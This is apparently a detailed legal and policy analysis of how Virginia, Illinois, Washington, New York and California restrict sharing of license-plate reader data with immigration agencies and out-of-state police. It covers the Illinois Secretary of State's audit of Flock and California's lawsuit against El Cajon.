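In Virginia, anyone who "willfully and intentionally" searches license-plate data for a purpose the law does not list, or shares the data unlawfully, commits a Class 1 misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail. The state cannot use evidence obtained through unlawful searches or sharing, but a criminal defendant can. This rule offers little protection to someone facing deportation, because the federal government brings those cases.

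### The non-cooperation laws

Under the *Illinois TRUST Act*, state and local police in Illinois may not "participate, support, or assist in any capacity" with an immigration agent's enforcement operations unless the agent presents a federal criminal warrant or federal law requires it. They also may not give ICE, CBP or any other federal agency enforcing civil immigration law direct access to a police database. The database ban resembles a recipient rule because it applies regardless of why the agency wants the data. The Illinois Attorney General's guidance lists the use of nonpublic databases among the kinds of help that police may not give immigration agents.

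The act still allows police to cooperate in criminal investigations, explicitly including those of HSI. It permits the kind of help that Evanston said it had given in a retail theft case. A department that gave HSI its own login for the same case would find that harder to defend, because an HSI agent could use the login for anything.

The database clause names federal agencies but not police departments in other states that might search on their behalf. *HB2706*, a bill from the Illinois General Assembly's 2025–2026 session, would extend the clause to third parties unless they certify that they will not use the data for civil immigration purposes. Under the existing act, the attorney general can subpoena records, question people under oath and ask a court to order a violator to stop. The act does not provide for fines or damages.

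Washington's equivalent is a provision of the Keep Washington Working Act. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Immigration and citizenship status*, state and local police may not give federal immigration authorities nonpublic personal information about an individual "in a noncriminal matter" unless state or federal law requires it. The provision fits the Yakima County searches for ICE well if the case was civil, because passing on a result would have given ICE information about the vehicle's driver. It also raises doubts about the eight agencies that explicitly shared with the Border Patrol, because they had no way to limit its agents to criminal cases.

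Whether the act covers plate data is still open to argument. A plate record identifies a car, and a police lawyer could say that this isn't personal information about an individual. That argument is weak when an agent already knows who owns the car and wants to find that person. Another section forbids Washington state agencies to use equipment or staff to support surveillance programs that target residents solely for their immigration status. City police are not state agencies, so the relevant rule for most Flock customers is the one on personal information. That rule carries no penalty of its own, though the state sued Adams County in 2025 over alleged violations of the act, including the sharing of residents' personal information.

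New York's rule was narrower still. Governor Andrew Cuomo's *Executive Order No. 170*, signed in 2017, forbids state employees, including police, to disclose information to federal immigration authorities for civil enforcement unless the law requires it. It also bars officers from using equipment to find someone wanted only for a civil immigration offense. But it applies to agencies and authorities under the governor's control, such as the State Police, while city, village and county police answer to local governments. In *NYIC Applauds Governor Cuomo's Executive Order*, the New York Immigration Coalition called on local law enforcement to "follow the Governor's lead", which suggests that the order did not already bind them. New York's later *Local cops, local crimes act* expressly covers municipal police.

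The non-cooperation laws are clearer than Virginia's act about alerts from ICE's list. Illinois counts every hit from the FBI database's Immigration Violator file as a civil immigration warrant, and its police may not detain anyone solely because of one or "otherwise comply with" it. They may contact another agency to find out whether a hit is civil or criminal. Washington also forbids police to take anyone into custody based solely on a civil immigration warrant, which state law defines to include civil warrants in that FBI database. Neither law expressly prevents a department from receiving the alert. Virginia allows alerts for anyone with "an outstanding warrant" without saying a judge must have issued it, so a department there could argue that ICE's administrative warrants qualify.

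### One search across five states

Suppose that in October 2025 an ICE officer asks a sheriff's deputy in Texas to find a man who has overstayed his visa, which is a civil violation. The deputy runs a national lookup on the man's plate and gives the reason as "investigation". The search reaches a police department in each of the five states. All five departments have enabled national lookup, and each has a camera that photographed the car within the past month. The deputy gives ICE the list of places where the car was photographed.

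Under the California attorney general's reading of state law, the police department broke the law when it opened its cameras to agencies outside the state, before the deputy ran a search. The deputy's reason and ICE's involvement are irrelevant under that reading. If El Cajon is right about the meaning of "public agency", the department could lawfully share data with Texas police, and it would be much harder to hold the department responsible for the later transfer to ICE.

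The deputy fits California's definition of an end-user because he uses a plate-reader system, but California may not be able to impose an end-user's duties on someone in Texas. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, filed in the El Cajon case, relies on a presumption that state laws do not govern events outside the state. The attorney general uses this presumption to help explain why "public agency" means a Californian agency, but it would also help the deputy argue that an end-user's duties do not bind him.

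If no California camera had photographed the car, the deputy would have learned only that there was no match. SB 34 forbids a department to share plate "information", so the department could argue that it had shared none in that search, though its standing grant of access would remain a problem. The Illinois statute avoids much of this argument because it also forbids camera owners to "allow access" for a prohibited purpose.

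If the Illinois department never obtained the declaration from the sheriff's office, it broke the law by sharing at all. If it did obtain one, it has a much stronger defense, because the statute bans sharing "for the purpose of" immigration enforcement without specifying whose purpose counts. The deputy had an immigration purpose, but the department had presumably joined national lookup to solve crimes and saw only "investigation" in its log. A court could reasonably find that the department had done what the law required.

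The sheriff's office would then have broken its promise, but the Illinois plate-reader law has no penalty for that. The TRUST Act covers only Illinois police, so it does not apply to the deputy. The Illinois department did not knowingly help an immigration agent or give ICE direct access. The legislature wanted to prevent exactly this kind of search, yet Illinois may not be able to readily hold anyone responsible for it.

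Virginia has the strongest case against the deputy. Overstaying a visa does not violate Virginia law, so his search had no permitted purpose, and the criminal penalty applies to "any person" who deliberately runs such a search. Entering only the word "investigation" is a separate breach because it gives no offense type. The Virginia department also has a legal problem because it let an outside agency into its system. However, it would commit a crime only if it shared the data willfully and intentionally, and an administrator who misunderstood the national setting might not have done so. To convict the deputy, prosecutors would have to prove the actual purpose of his search, that he knew what he was searching, and that a Virginia court could try him for a search he ran from Texas. They would be unlikely to attempt this for a misdemeanor.

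In Washington, much depends on whether the deputy counts as a federal immigration authority, which the state defines to include anyone "acting as an agent of" the Department of Homeland Security. A deputy working under a 287(g) agreement may well fit that definition, because he is exercising powers that ICE has delegated to him. It is less clear that a deputy doing ICE a favor fits. Even if he does, the Washington department supplied the data automatically and without knowing why he wanted it. The legislature wrote the provision in 2019 for officers who hand information to federal agents, and joining a nationwide search network is not obviously the same act.

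New York's order would probably have no effect. If a village police department owns the cameras, the order does not bind it. If the State Police own them, the order binds them, but the data went to a Texas sheriff's office, and no state employee disclosed it for the purpose of immigration enforcement. Troopers could break the order in a different case, for example by running the plate for ICE themselves.

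### Checking the recipient or checking the reason

If the deputy had typed "immigration" instead, the California result would have been the same. In Illinois, the department's network audit would have shown an apparent violation, and its administrator would have had good reason to cut off the sheriff's office. Much of the appeal of a recipient rule is that an auditor can enforce it by reading a department's sharing settings, without working out any officer's purpose. California's attorney general, for example, used El Cajon's own transparency portal to document the city's sharing with police in Texas and Alabama.

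The settings have to be complete, though. An auditor who relied on Renton's sharing report would have missed the city's probable membership in national lookup. A rule about who may receive data also does not stop misuse inside a permitted agency, such as the use of a borrowed login in Palos Heights.

The limits hinder ordinary criminal investigations. If a gunman flees from Las Vegas to Los Angeles, Nevada detectives cannot search California's cameras under the attorney general's reading of the law. A California officer who ran the plate and sent them the result would also be transferring plate data to an agency outside the state. The order that the attorney general wants against El Cajon makes an exception for a lawful court order, so the detectives could still get the records, but more slowly. They would also have to suspect that the car was in California before asking for the records,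 whereas a national lookup is useful when police don't know where to look.

California's attorney general justifies that drawback by arguing that the state loses control of plate data once an outside agency has it. The hypothetical search supports his argument, because by the time anyone in Illinois could discover the deputy's purpose, ICE would already have the list of places, and cutting off the sheriff's office would not get it back.

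A purpose rule lets the Las Vegas detectives search at once, but it depends on officers telling the truth about their reasons and gives them an incentive to be vague. An officer who types "ICE" exposes his department to an investigation, while a colleague who types "investigation" for the same work attracts no attention. After the publicity of 2025, any officer who followed the news knew which words to avoid. A declaration like Illinois's does not solve this, because it shows only that someone at the outside agency made a promise, perhaps long before the search and without the searching officer's knowledge.

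Virginia's required case number offers a better check, since an auditor who can see the case file can compare the two. A Virginia department can check its own officers this way, and the state can require the same of every other police force within its borders, but it cannot make a Texas sheriff open his records. The limit on recipients therefore keeps data in Virginia and also restricts access to agencies whose stated reasons someone in the state has the power to check. It also causes many of the same delays as in California when a suspect crosses the state line.

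## Illinois: the Secretary of State's audit

The first public test of Illinois's purpose rule involved a search about abortion, not immigration. In May 2025 an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman whose family said she had ended her own pregnancy. Some of the cameras were in Mount Prospect, a suburb northwest of Chicago. After 404 Media reported the search, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced an investigation on June 12.

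The Illinois Secretary of State is an elected official whose office registers vehicles and licenses drivers. Secretary Giannoulias, a Democrat, had promoted the 2023 plate-reader law. His office generally handles state policy on plate readers, according to *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (Adams, 2025).

### The search from Texas

Flock denies that the search had anything to do with enforcing abortion law. In a statement published the same day, Flock Safety (2025) relayed the sheriff's account that the woman's family feared she was hurt and asked for help, so the sheriff's office used the widest search available. According to this account, she turned up safe in Dallas a couple of days later and was never a suspect or charged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later published records that contradict this account. According to those records,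 deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman.

This disagreement matters because Illinois law restricts the sharing of plate data by purpose. Illinois police may share the data to help a Texas sheriff find a missing person, but not to help him investigate someone under a law that interferes with reproductive health care. The deputies may have had both aims, and the statute has no rule for searches with mixed purposes.

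Giannoulias also faulted Mount Prospect's police for setting up their system so that outside agencies could search it without first promising in writing to respect the Illinois limits. State law forbids sharing data without that promise, whatever the search is for. Walczyk adds in *Giannoulias Cracks Down on Unlawful Use of License Plate Reader Data*, a press release from the Secretary of State's office, that a department must deny requests like the one from Texas. But national lookup returns results automatically, so nobody in Mount Prospect had a chance to deny that request.

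Flock gave a different account of the missing promises, saying that outside agencies had affirmed in its system that they would comply with Illinois law. Both accounts could be true if those agencies accepted Flock's terms electronically and never sent anything to Mount Prospect. The statute requires a "written declaration" from the outside agency but does not say whether an electronic form collected by a vendor is enough. If it is, Mount Prospect has a good defense, and most of the blame falls on the agencies that broke their promises. If it isn't, many Illinois departments in national lookup were probably breaking the law every day, even when the outside agency was looking for a stolen car.

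### The immigration searches in Mount Prospect

Giannoulias's office also found 262 immigration-related searches in Mount Prospect's data between January 14 and April 30, 2025, an average of more than two a day. He said that 46 out-of-state agencies had searched Illinois records in violation of state law. The Daily Herald's *Secretary of State* reports that his office told Flock to block those 46. Flock said it had removed 47 agencies since May, which suggests that the two lists were nearly the same.

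The 262 searches call for the same caution as the entries in the Danville log. The office did not explain in its announcement how it decided that a search was related to immigration, and some officers may have been helping HSI with criminal cases. Many of the searches probably covered Danville's cameras too, so adding the two totals would count those searches twice.

Danville officials had responded to their log by saying that their own police were not running searches on ICE's behalf. Giannoulias held the outside agencies responsible. He told reporters that whether the agencies had broken the law maliciously or by mistake was "almost irrelevant".

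Flock was more lenient, cutting off an agency's access to Illinois data only if the agency had affirmed compliance and then run "multiple searches" for forbidden reasons. A department with one such search could keep its access. The company also introduced a filter meant to exclude Illinois cameras from any search whose stated reason contained forbidden terms.

The state's police chiefs did not dispute that there was a problem. The Illinois Association of Chiefs of Police's *ALPR National Lookup Policy Enforcement and Illinois Data Use* (2025) said the association had reminded its members to manage access strictly according to state law, and called for "proper vetting and formal agreements" with outside partners. It is hard to see how a department could vet thousands of agencies individually, and national lookup appeals to police largely because it doesn't require them to.

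### Twelve police agencies

In June, Giannoulias promised a system of audits. His office began with a sample of 12 local law enforcement agencies to see how Flock was sharing their data and announced the results on August 25.

When the office announced the audit's results, it did not name the 12 agencies, explain how it had chosen them, or say which records it had requested or which months they covered. Hannah Blatt, a spokeswoman, said the agencies had "participated" but declined to say more because the investigation was continuing, according to a news report that Miller quotes. The office appears never to have published a full report. Its findings are known from press releases, a video statement and Giannoulias's interviews.

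Outsiders therefore cannot check this audit as they can check the University of Washington study, which named the departments and compared their settings with their logs. The audit also covered only 12 agencies, while more than 500 in Illinois were using Flock in 2026, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Flock’s controversial license plate readers*. A sample that small cannot establish how common forbidden searches were across the state. It can reveal a fault in software that all the agencies share, and Giannoulias announced such a finding.

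The volume of records may explain why the office did not examine more agencies. Giannoulias called the work "cumbersome" in an interview with the Chicago television station ABC7 (Markoff, Tressel and Jones, 2025, *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*). When Oak Park's police audited their own network, they counted 171,407 statewide searches in January 2025 alone (Oak Park Police Department, 2025). The 28 searches that a DEA agent had run on a Palos Heights detective's login made up about one in 6,000 of these. A keyword search could find those 28, but an auditor would have to compare the log with case files at hundreds of departments to catch searches logged with false reasons.

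### The August findings

The office's press release, published by Citizen Newspaper Group as *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, reports that the audit found Flock "did not have proper safeguards in place for data sharing" and had let CBP search Illinois cameras under a pilot program. The office said Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot. Giannoulias ordered the company to cut off CBP's access. By then, Flock had paused its federal pilots nationwide.

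The first finding is well supported, even without a published report, because Langley largely conceded it. He wrote that Flock had not created "distinct permissions and protocols" to make federal users comply with local rules. IPM Newsroom's *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, a story by the nonprofit Capitol News Illinois, reports that fourteen Illinois departments listed their sharing partners on Flock's transparency portals. At the end of August, those departments were still sharing data with a total of 551 agencies outside Illinois, including police in Texas, Oklahoma and Missouri.

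The lists also included the US Postal Inspection Service, the inspector general of the federal General Services Administration and an Air Force base. None is an immigration agency, and an Illinois department may have good reasons to work with postal inspectors. But the lists show that hundreds of other agencies still had access after 46 were blocked in June. The Illinois department needed a written declaration for each police force that still had access.

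Nobody disputes the second finding, that CBP could search Illinois cameras. Flock disputes that this was illegal.

### Which law did CBP's access break?

Giannoulias called the sharing "a clear violation of the state law", and some news reports repeated this as fact, including Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). The Associated Press' *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* was more careful, noting that Giannoulias "didn't say that the agency was seeking immigration-related information". Holly Beilin, a Flock representative, told the Illinois Times, a Springfield weekly, that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking or some other matter outside civil immigration enforcement.

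The Illinois General Assembly wrote the plate-reader law's ban for state and local jurisdictions, not federal agencies. CBP's purpose would be decisive if the law applied to CBP, but a court could find that it did not, even if a CBP agent had typed "deportation" before every search.

The history of the law gives little support to Giannoulias's position. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3326* (2023) listed the agencies, including the federal government, that could receive plate data to find a vehicle or person reasonably suspected of involvement in a crime. The final law omits the whole list. Because the list also included local police in Illinois, who can certainly still receive the data, its removal doesn't show that legislators decided to keep federal agencies out. More likely, they replaced a limit on recipients with a limit on purposes and didn't deal with federal agencies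 at all.

The TRUST Act is a better basis for the accusation. It forbids Illinois police to give CBP direct access to their databases, whatever CBP is looking for, so the Associated Press's caveat matters much less. WAND, a television station in central Illinois, reported the episode as a TRUST Act violation. Giannoulias said in his press release that the violation was of the law his office had initiated, and mentioned the TRUST Act only when he urged local police to check whom they had given access.

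Giannoulias was accusing Flock, but the TRUST Act restricts police. If CBP's access violated the act, the violators were the Illinois departments whose cameras it searched. They would have a reasonable excuse, because Flock had told its customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security. A court might well decide that a department had not given CBP access if it did not know CBP had it.

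Giannoulias was therefore probably right that Illinois law prohibited CBP's access, but he had a weak case that Flock had broken the law by providing it. He had a stronger case over the searches by police in other states. Those officers, unlike CBP's, worked for state or local jurisdictions. Some had given immigration as their reason for searching, and Flock's software had let them search Illinois cameras anyway. Giannoulias made that complaint too, but news coverage focused on CBP's involvement.

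### Flock's defense

Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, told ABC7 that the audit had found a communication error. Only some people at the company had known about the pilot. This may explain why Flock gave its customers false assurances, but it doesn't justify the access, which would have been the same if every employee had known.

Haley also said that federal agencies had to promise not to use the data for forbidden purposes. Such a promise cannot have been much of a barrier, because some Border Patrol users typed "immigration" when they searched cameras in Washington State that summer.

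Flock also argued, in its statement to WAND, that police agencies were "in complete control" of who could access their systems. Beilin told the Illinois Times that departments were responsible if they shared data inappropriately. This is partly true, since an administrator in each department had chosen to join national lookup. But Flock had added CBP to the network without making sure those administrators knew. Flock also had a good deal of control over access, since it was able to cut off 47 outside agencies from the whole state's cameras when Giannoulias asked.

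Flock made a fairer point when it told WAND that most jurisdictions do not require it to keep a permanent log of searches, and that not all of its competitors keep one. Without Flock's log, Giannoulias would have had much less to audit.

### Orders without penalties

Giannoulias "ordered" and "instructed" Flock to cut off access, but his legal power to do so is uncertain. His office has said that the Illinois Vehicle Code authorizes it to administer the plate-reader law and to audit companies' data. The plate-reader law is part of that code but does not mention the Secretary of State, audits or orders, so Giannoulias must rely on his general authority over the code. Flock complied, and nobody appears to have tested in court how far that authority extends over a private vendor.

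In June the Secretary of State's office had warned that outside agencies could lose access to Illinois data and jeopardize their eligibility for state and federal grants if they broke their declarations. The plate-reader law provides for neither penalty. Flock did cut off some agencies' access, but no agency appears to have lost a grant.

Giannoulias had little direct power over Illinois police, who answer to their cities and counties. In August he could only call on them to re-examine their agreements with Flock. The attorney general, by contrast, has powers under the TRUST Act that include subpoenas and court orders. Giannoulias's office contacted the attorney general in June and was still in talks with him in August, but would not describe the talks. Flock said it was unaware of any investigation. The attorney general's office also had access to Flock data. As of December 2026, the state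 appears not to have fined or sued Flock or any Illinois police department over these searches.

The Secretary of State's leverage came mainly from publicity and Flock's wish to keep its Illinois customers. This pressure got CBP and dozens of police agencies removed within weeks, probably faster than a lawsuit would have. But it left the legal questions unanswered, and a company with less to lose could have refused to remove them.

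### Forest Park

Giannoulias had told ABC7 that other plate-reader companies were subject to the same audits. On September 5, 2025, his office announced that police in Forest Park, a suburb west of Chicago, had given CBP access to their plate data through a Motorola Solutions system. Motorola then helped the village shut off sharing with CBP and other federal agencies, according to the office's statement, which Citizen Newspaper Group published as *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

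Forest Park Review's *Officials discover Forest Park license plate data shared with ICE* instead identifies ICE as the recipient. It reports that a Motorola representative called the mayor, Rory Hoskins, on September 3 and told him that ICE had unauthorized access. The TRUST Act covers both agencies, so the difference matters little legally. The village thanked the Secretary of State's office and Motorola and promised to prevent "any future unauthorized data sharing" (Forest Park Review, 2025).

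Forest Park is a simpler TRUST Act case than Flock's pilot, because Giannoulias's office said the police department itself had given CBP access. The village called the sharing "unauthorized," which suggests that its leaders had not intended it. The case also suggests that the problem was not limited to Flock, since a department could switch to a competitor and still end up sharing its cameras with the Border Patrol.

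### Evanston, Oak Park and Springfield

The day after the August announcement, Evanston switched off its 19 Flock cameras and gave notice that it would end its contract on September 26. In a statement, the city cited the audit and Flock's admission that it had lacked proper controls for federal users, calling both "deeply troubling". Flock contested the termination as a breach of contract, though Haley said he hoped to win such communities back.

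Oak Park's trustees voted to cancel the village's Flock contract on August 5, almost three weeks before Giannoulias announced his findings, though some coverage presented the decision as another response to his audit. The trustees feared that federal immigration agents could obtain the village's data, contrary to its sanctuary ordinance. Two trustees had proposed turning off the eight cameras for 90 days while the police finished their own audit.

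Oak Park's police had already suspended sharing, even with other Illinois agencies, unless the police chief approved it. That would have kept out the Palos Heights account, but it also made the shared network much less useful to detectives.

Springfield, the state capital, kept its cameras. It had started with 83 under a two-year contract, approved in December 2021, that cost $207,000 a year. By August 2025, Flock's portal listed 135. The police chief, Joe Behl, said that plate readers had brought "great results" in solving crimes and that Springfield did not share its data with federal agencies.

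That assurance covered only part of the problem. The 46 agencies that Giannoulias wanted blocked were police forces from other states, and the Border Patrol had had access to data from departments in Washington that had not authorized it by name. Ed Yohnka of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois told the Illinois Times that once a city shares its data, its privacy rules protect drivers only as well as the least careful agency with access does. Springfield could have reduced the risk by limiting its sharing while keeping the cameras. Giving them up would have been a bigger loss for Springfield than for Evanston or Oak Park, because it had far more cameras and its police relied on them heavily.

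Most Illinois departments that used Flock stayed with it. Jackson (2026), in *How many Flock cameras are in Illinois?*, reported in November 2026 that researchers estimated that the state had more than 5,300 plate-tracking cameras. But opposition continued in some suburbs. Miller (2026), in *Flock coverage roundup*, quotes a local report that Riverside's trustees voted 4–2 in October 2026 not to renew a contract for two cameras. The village's police said plate readers had helped them solve 57 cases since 2024. One trustee argued that the department had not followed its own policy on regular audits, and pointed to searches of Riverside's data with reasons such as "LMAO". The public safety director replied that the police had corrected problems immediately, some of them after residents pointed them out.

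### Findings in 2026

The Secretary of State's office does not appear to have announced another finding about immigration agencies after Forest Park. In October 2026 a Washington Post investigation, which Miller also quotes, reported that an analyst at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had used the Flock system of the police in Richmond, Virginia, to search for an immigrant in Illinois. Flock alerted Richmond that two of the analyst's searches, which had "ICE" in the query field, had reached Illinois data.

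Flock's filter, introduced on June 12, 2025, was supposed to catch that word. If the analyst ran the searches after that date, the filter failed at a simple task. If the searches came earlier, Flock found them afterwards and told Richmond, but the analyst had already seen any results.

Most of the Illinois cases that came to light in the fall of 2026 concerned officers accused of using the cameras for private purposes. ABC7 counted at least 14 investigations of alleged misuse in the Chicago area. Prosecutors charged a Waukegan officer with five counts of official misconduct after the police found many searches of vehicles belonging to department employees and people connected to them. The Saline County sheriff's office in southern Illinois suspended its use of Flock after prosecutors charged a former deputy with misusing the system (Ritter and Parker, *Saline County Sheriff’s Office suspends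 use of Flock system after deputy charged*, December 3, 2026).

Even these cases are legally uncertain. Records show that a Naperville officer tracked plates, including those of a girlfriend and her former fiancé, hundreds of times for private reasons. His lawyer argues that this may have broken an employee manual but not a law (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Prosecutors can try charging an Illinois officer with official misconduct. They would have a much harder time charging a Texas deputy who searches Illinois cameras for ICE, since the plate-reader law creates no offense. A bill to allow lawsuits over plate-reader violations, including civil penalties against vendors, was still in the legislature's rules committee in September 2026.

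## California: the attorney general's suit against El Cajon and who else can enforce the law

Since 2016, a California law, SB 34, has let people sue if they are harmed by the misuse of license-plate data. Illinois legislators were still considering such a right in the fall of 2026. But SB 34 didn't make any state official responsible for enforcing it, and for most of the next decade, police departments that shared data outside the state risked little more than criticism. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued El Cajon, a San Diego suburb whose police department had shared data this way.

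### The first decade of SB 34

The California State Auditor, who examines public agencies for the legislature, published a review of plate readers in February 2020. At least 230 law enforcement agencies in the state used them. Los Angeles alone was storing 320 million images, 99.9 percent of which showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist when photographed. The auditor, who could only recommend changes, urged police to bring their policies into line with state law, secure the data better and consider more carefully whom they shared it with. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*, the main brief in the El Cajon case, relies on this review, including the auditor's warning that each grant of access increases the risk that the images will be misused.

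In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union's California branches and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the sheriff of Marin County, north of San Francisco, for sharing drivers' locations with ICE, CBP and police in other states. The sheriff settled in 2022 and agreed to share the data only with other law enforcement agencies in California and to pay $49,000 in legal fees, according to inewsource, an investigative newsroom in San Diego.

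A settlement binds only the parties who sign it. The same year, inewsource found that five of the ten law enforcement agencies in San Diego County were sharing plate data with agencies across the country. Jerry Hill, the former state senator who had sponsored SB 34, said this was exactly what legislators had tried to prevent. Escondido's city attorney defended the sharing by arguing that police in other states counted as public agencies under the law, but the city later changed its practice. El Cajon was not among the five because it then used a different company's cameras and did not share the data.

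Even the Marin County sheriff's office may have violated the settlement. In October 2026 the Point Reyes Light, a local newspaper, reported from network audits that the office had shared data with federal and out-of-state agencies in late 2024, including 254,131 times in November. ACLU of Northern California's *Marin County Sheriff's Office Shared Automated License Plate Reader Information* calls this a clear violation of both the law and the settlement. The total probably counts searches that included Marin's cameras, not records that outside agencies received. Even so, the office had settled a lawsuit over this kind of sharing and should have known which agencies could search its cameras.

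Bonta's office sent its interpretation of the law to every state and local law enforcement agency in California on October 27, 2023. The bulletin advised them that "public agency" does not include federal agencies or those of other states, so police may not share plate data with either. The ACLU of Northern California commended this interpretation in its *Response to the Office of the Attorney General's Information Bulletin* (2024). Within two weeks, the group had also published an article in which it asked why police were refusing to follow the law.

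### Nineteen cities out of twenty

The attorney general's office then sent letters to 20 cities, and 19 worked with it to come into compliance, according to a spokesperson for the office. Hoodline's *Bonta Tells El Cajon To Hit The Brakes On License Plate Data* (2026) relays the statement, which the spokesperson gave to the television station NBC 7.

That is a good result for letters that carried no penalty, but they may not be the only cause. Flock switched off national lookup for its California customers in early 2025, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026). Any city on the list that used Flock would then have lost most of its out-of-state searchers, whatever it decided about the letter.

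Cities other than those 20 may also have had problems. In July 2026 police in Pleasanton, east of San Francisco Bay, acknowledged flaws in their previous plate-reader system after a citizens' coalition from Oakland obtained records. Trujano (2026), in *Pleasanton PD admits feds previously had access to license plate reader data*, reported that the system had given federal agencies access to the data, in violation of state law and the city's own rules. CBS News' *Audit raises questions over who is accessing Elk Grove license plate camera* describes a similar allegation near Sacramento, where residents did their own audit and concluded that agencies outside the state may have had access. In August a public radio station in northern California asked Bonta's office whether the police in Chico could face scrutiny for sharing data outside the state (Vasek, 2026, *Will California investigate Chico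 police license plate data sharing?*).

Residents and reporters uncovered these cases using the same kind of records as the researchers in Illinois and Washington. The attorney general's office could have requested those records too, with more authority.

### People v. El Cajon

El Cajon was the twentieth city. The attorney general's office wrote to its police department in August 2024 and spoke with the city attorney by phone on June 25, 2025. It wrote again on August 21, asking the city to confirm by September 12 that it would stop sharing data outside California. The city did not reply. On October 3, Bonta sued the city, its police department and its police chief, Jeremiah Larson, in San Diego Superior Court.

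CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization covering California government, reported that the city had shared data with agencies in more than two dozen states. In January 2026 the attorney general's office counted over 100 outside agencies with access, including the sheriff's offices of Brevard County, Florida, and Shelby County, Tennessee. The city had listed these agencies on its transparency portal.

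The Times of San Diego (2025) reports that Bonta gave two reasons for suing: the Trump administration's mass deportation effort, and California's loss of control over how outside agencies use or pass on the data. Only the second has much to do with SB 34. Because the law restricts who may receive the data, Bonta does not have to prove that anyone used El Cajon's cameras to find an immigrant.

The attorney general asked the court for a writ of mandate, an order that makes an official or a public body carry out a legal duty. To get one, the state must show that the city has a duty that leaves it no discretion, that the public has a right to have the city perform it, and that no other adequate remedy exists. The attorney general's office argues that "shall not" in the statute leaves no discretion, and that stopping the sharing is the only remedy because nobody can recall data that has already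 left the state. Those arguments are strong if the law forbids the sharing, which El Cajon disputes.

### What "public agency" means

According to the state's brief, El Cajon accepts that SB 34 prohibits sharing license-plate data with federal agencies. The city and the state disagree about whether the law also prohibits sharing it with police in other states.

The attorney general's office interprets "the state" in SB 34's definition of a public agency as California, and "any city" as any city in California. It cites another part of the law, which requires a public agency to let residents comment at a public meeting before it starts using plate readers. Because California cannot order a police department in Ohio to hold a public meeting, "public agency" must mean a California agency in that provision, and the office argues that it should mean the same in the sharing ban.

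El Cajon can reply that the words "any city" contain no geographical limit. Escondido's city attorney put forward this reading in 2022. On this reading, the Houston police are an agency of a city and may receive the data. The requirement for a public meeting would not rule this out, because the limits of California's power, not the definition, prevent the state from imposing that duty on Houston.

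The words "the state" are a problem for El Cajon's reading. If they mean California while "any city" means any city in the country, El Cajon could share with the Houston police but not with the Texas state police. It is hard to see why a legislature would want that. The city could avoid the problem by reading "the state" as "any state", but the legislature could easily have written "any state", as it wrote "any city" immediately afterward.

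The law's purpose also supports the state's position. SB 34 places duties on California agencies but not on a sheriff in Tennessee, so El Cajon's reading would let a department send the data to places where the law no longer protects it.

The state's evidence from the law's history is weaker. A predecessor bill in 2014 defined a public agency as "every state agency and every local agency", and SB 34 used the same words until the Assembly changed them to the present text in July 2015. The attorney general's office treats the new "the" as a deliberate decision to keep data inside California. That is possible, but "every state agency" in a California bill would normally mean California's agencies anyway, and the drafters may only have been tidying the wording. The brief also cites a 2025 bill, later vetoed, that endorsed the office's reading, but the views of legislators in 2025 are poor evidence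 of what a different group meant ten years earlier.

On the text and the purpose together, the state has the better argument. It would be a surprise if El Cajon won.

### The city's public-safety case

El Cajon's mayor, Bill Wells, told CalMatters that the city shares its data because police in other states "also give us information about potential bad guys". He called the suit an overreach and El Cajon a "sovereign city". Larson, the police chief, said in a statement that shared databases let departments exchange information instantly instead of making time-consuming phone calls.

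The case for sharing plate data with other states is reasonable as policy, since a fugitive from Arizona can reach El Cajon in an afternoon. A police lieutenant gave inewsource two examples of out-of-state sharing that had helped catch suspects, in Florida and in Texas. Two cases are not many for a department whose cameras thousands of agencies could once search, and El Cajon does not appear to have published a fuller count. A month before the suit, the department also publicized a hit-and-run arrest that it credited to plate readers and tips from residents, but police can usually solve a case like that without giving agencies in other states access to their cameras.

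SB 34 has no exception for sharing that solves crimes, so the city's argument is mainly a case for changing the law. It could have some influence on how a judge reads the current law, because courts try to avoid interpretations with absurd results. The result might be absurd if Florida detectives could never learn where a murderer had driven, but they could still get the records with a court order. The delay is sometimes serious, but it is not absurd.

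Wells dismissed the concerns about immigrants and abortion patients as "ludicrous" and said the city does not share information with ICE. That may be accurate, but El Cajon shared data with agencies in Florida and Georgia that could pass it to ICE, so Wells did not address Bonta's point about control.

### The orders sought, and the wait for a ruling

The state wants the court to order El Cajon to stop sharing plate data with agencies outside California, to declare that SB 34 forbids sharing it with federal and out-of-state agencies, and to permanently bar the city from doing so. It has not asked for a fine for past sharing, so the city has little financial reason to give in early. Wells told NBC 7 that El Cajon would not stop unless a judge ordered it to, according to Hoodline.

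Bonta told inewsource that he hoped a ruling would "put this issue to bed". A trial judge could settle the matter for El Cajon, but a California trial court's decision does not bind other courts. Another city could adopt El Cajon's reading of the law, and Bonta would have to sue again. Only a published decision from the Court of Appeal or the state Supreme Court would settle the question statewide, so if the state wins at trial, it may gain more if the city appeals.

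The state's brief lists a hearing before Judge Richard Whitney for February 19, 2026, though Hoodline gave the date as February 13. The case was still pending in August, when the San Mateo grand jury described El Cajon as the only California agency with out-of-state Flock sharing relationships, and on October 21 (Coffey (2026), in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*). As of December 2026, 14 months after Bonta sued, the judge appears not to have ruled.

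### El Cajon's logs

In February 2026, Eva Tang asked El Cajon for records of searches connected with another California city. El Cajon said it could not filter Flock's logs that way and instead gave her its complete organization and network audits from July 2023 to mid-January 2026. *Data update* (2026), from Have I Been Flocked?, analyzes both audits.

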